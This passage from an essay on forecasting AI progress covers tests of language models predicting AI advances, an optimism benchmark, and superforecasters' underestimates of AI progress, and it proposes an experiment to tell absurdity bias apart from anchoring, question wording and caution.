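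Wu and colleagues also asked the models whether an advance would happen by a certain date, mixing real advances with altered versions that had not occurred. No model got more than 53% right, while always answering "no" would have scored 57%. Two of the models, including GPT-5.4, leaned toward "yes", so they weren't dismissing every strange idea. The models were better at identifying the method that would make an advance possible. GPT-5.4 picked the right one of four 79% of the time.

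LLaMA 3.3 was the most accurate on dates but the worst at choosing methods, which suggests its dates owed little to scientific insight. The models' answers clustered around a few dates, and a model will score well if the date it gives most often happens to fall within the test period. On 100 questions about AI research, people did better than GPT-4o with the same information, scoring 0.65 against 0.54 on dates (where 1 is the exact month). But the advances had already happened when people answered, and some may have half remembered them despite being told to skip any they recognised.

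Although the models' forecasts of AI progress were too late, most of those tested were optimistic about everyday plans. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models for the probability that a plan would succeed and, separately, that it would fail. The two answers should add up to 100%. Fourteen models leaned toward success, including GPT-5.4, whose probability of success was about ten percentage points higher than its probability of failure implied. Models had also come close to superforecasters on general questions. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the Forecasting Research Institute estimated that they would draw level in November 2026, give or take about a year.

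### Was absurdity the cause?

Absurdity bias is a poor explanation for most of the low forecasts, because they were about things that do not sound absurd. Few people would find it absurd that three companies might earn $30 billion a year, or that a program might score 82% on a test when the last one scored 35%. People who were already sure that AI would soon transform the world also forecast too low. Even Yudkowsky, who named the bias and wrote about how to avoid it, expected deep learning to advance more slowly than it did.

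The Olympiad forecast is the most likely example of absurdity bias. In 2022, the idea that a machine would win gold within three years would have sounded like science fiction to many people, and superforecasters gave it a 1 in 43 chance. But they could have reached a similar number without absurdity bias.

Forecasters may have anchored on the trend or on the latest score. This would explain the programming forecast of 14%, which was one problem above the existing record, and the revenue forecasts of another year of doubling or tripling. Staying near the trend works well on most questions. In the 2022 tournament, individuals failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. But forecasts that stay near the trend will be too low whenever progress speeds up.

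The wording of a question can also lower a forecast. Before the 2025 Olympiad, fifteen forecasters answered Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* with a median date of November 2025. OpenAI's winning model in July was experimental, so it didn't meet the requirement of being publicly available at the time. Someone who expected a laboratory to win gold in July but not to release the model until autumn would have given the same date as someone who expected slower progress.

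A third possibility is that forecasters avoid predicting large changes of any kind. The tournament gives some evidence against this, because the same groups predicted far too much progress in climate technology. That pattern is still consistent with absurdity bias, since cheap hydrogen sounds much less strange than a machine that wins mathematics medals. It is harder to argue that superforecasters find AI absurd in general, because they are the most bullish group on whether AI will outdo them at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes the Institute's finding that the median superforecaster expects this by 2028. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the finding is the Institute's.

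Forecasters' written reasons could help to separate these causes. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, analysed 1.7 million words of these reasons to find out why some forecasters expected fast progress and others slow progress. A researcher could search the same text for forecasters who call an outcome ridiculous or like science fiction without naming an obstacle to it, and check whether their forecasts are lower and less accurate than those of forecasters who name one. But people do not always know why they chose a number. Someone who finds an outcome absurd may feel they need a better reason, and write that the benchmark is hard.

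An experiment would be more reliable. Researchers could give all participants the same past scores and sample problems, and randomly vary how they ask about the next score.

| What the researchers vary | Cause, if it changes the forecasts |
|---|---|
| Whether they call the outcome "a score of 80%" or "a machine that out-thinks the best young mathematicians" | Absurdity |
| Whether they print the current record beside the answer box or on an earlier page | Anchoring |
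| Whether any credible result counts, or only one from a public model | Wording |
| Whether forecasters will see their names published beside their answers | Caution |

The two descriptions in the first row have to refer to the same result, and participants have to know this. Otherwise, the grander description could lower forecasts just by making the task sound harder. With 200 people for each description, and answers that typically vary by 20 points, the experiment would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about six points. The superforecasters' errors on some benchmarks were probably larger than that, so the experiment should detect the effect of absurdity if it caused most of those errors.

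A lower forecast under the grander description would show only that people were using the absurdity heuristic. To test whether it biased them, the researchers would have to show both groups new evidence, such as several unexpectedly high scores, and see whether the gap between their forecasts narrowed.

The experiment could also include long-range questions, which sound most absurd and will take longest to resolve. Grading short-range forecasts is a poor substitute. In the tournament, accurate and inaccurate short-range forecasters were equally worried about human extinction, and the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that short-term accuracy is limited evidence about whose long-term views to trust.
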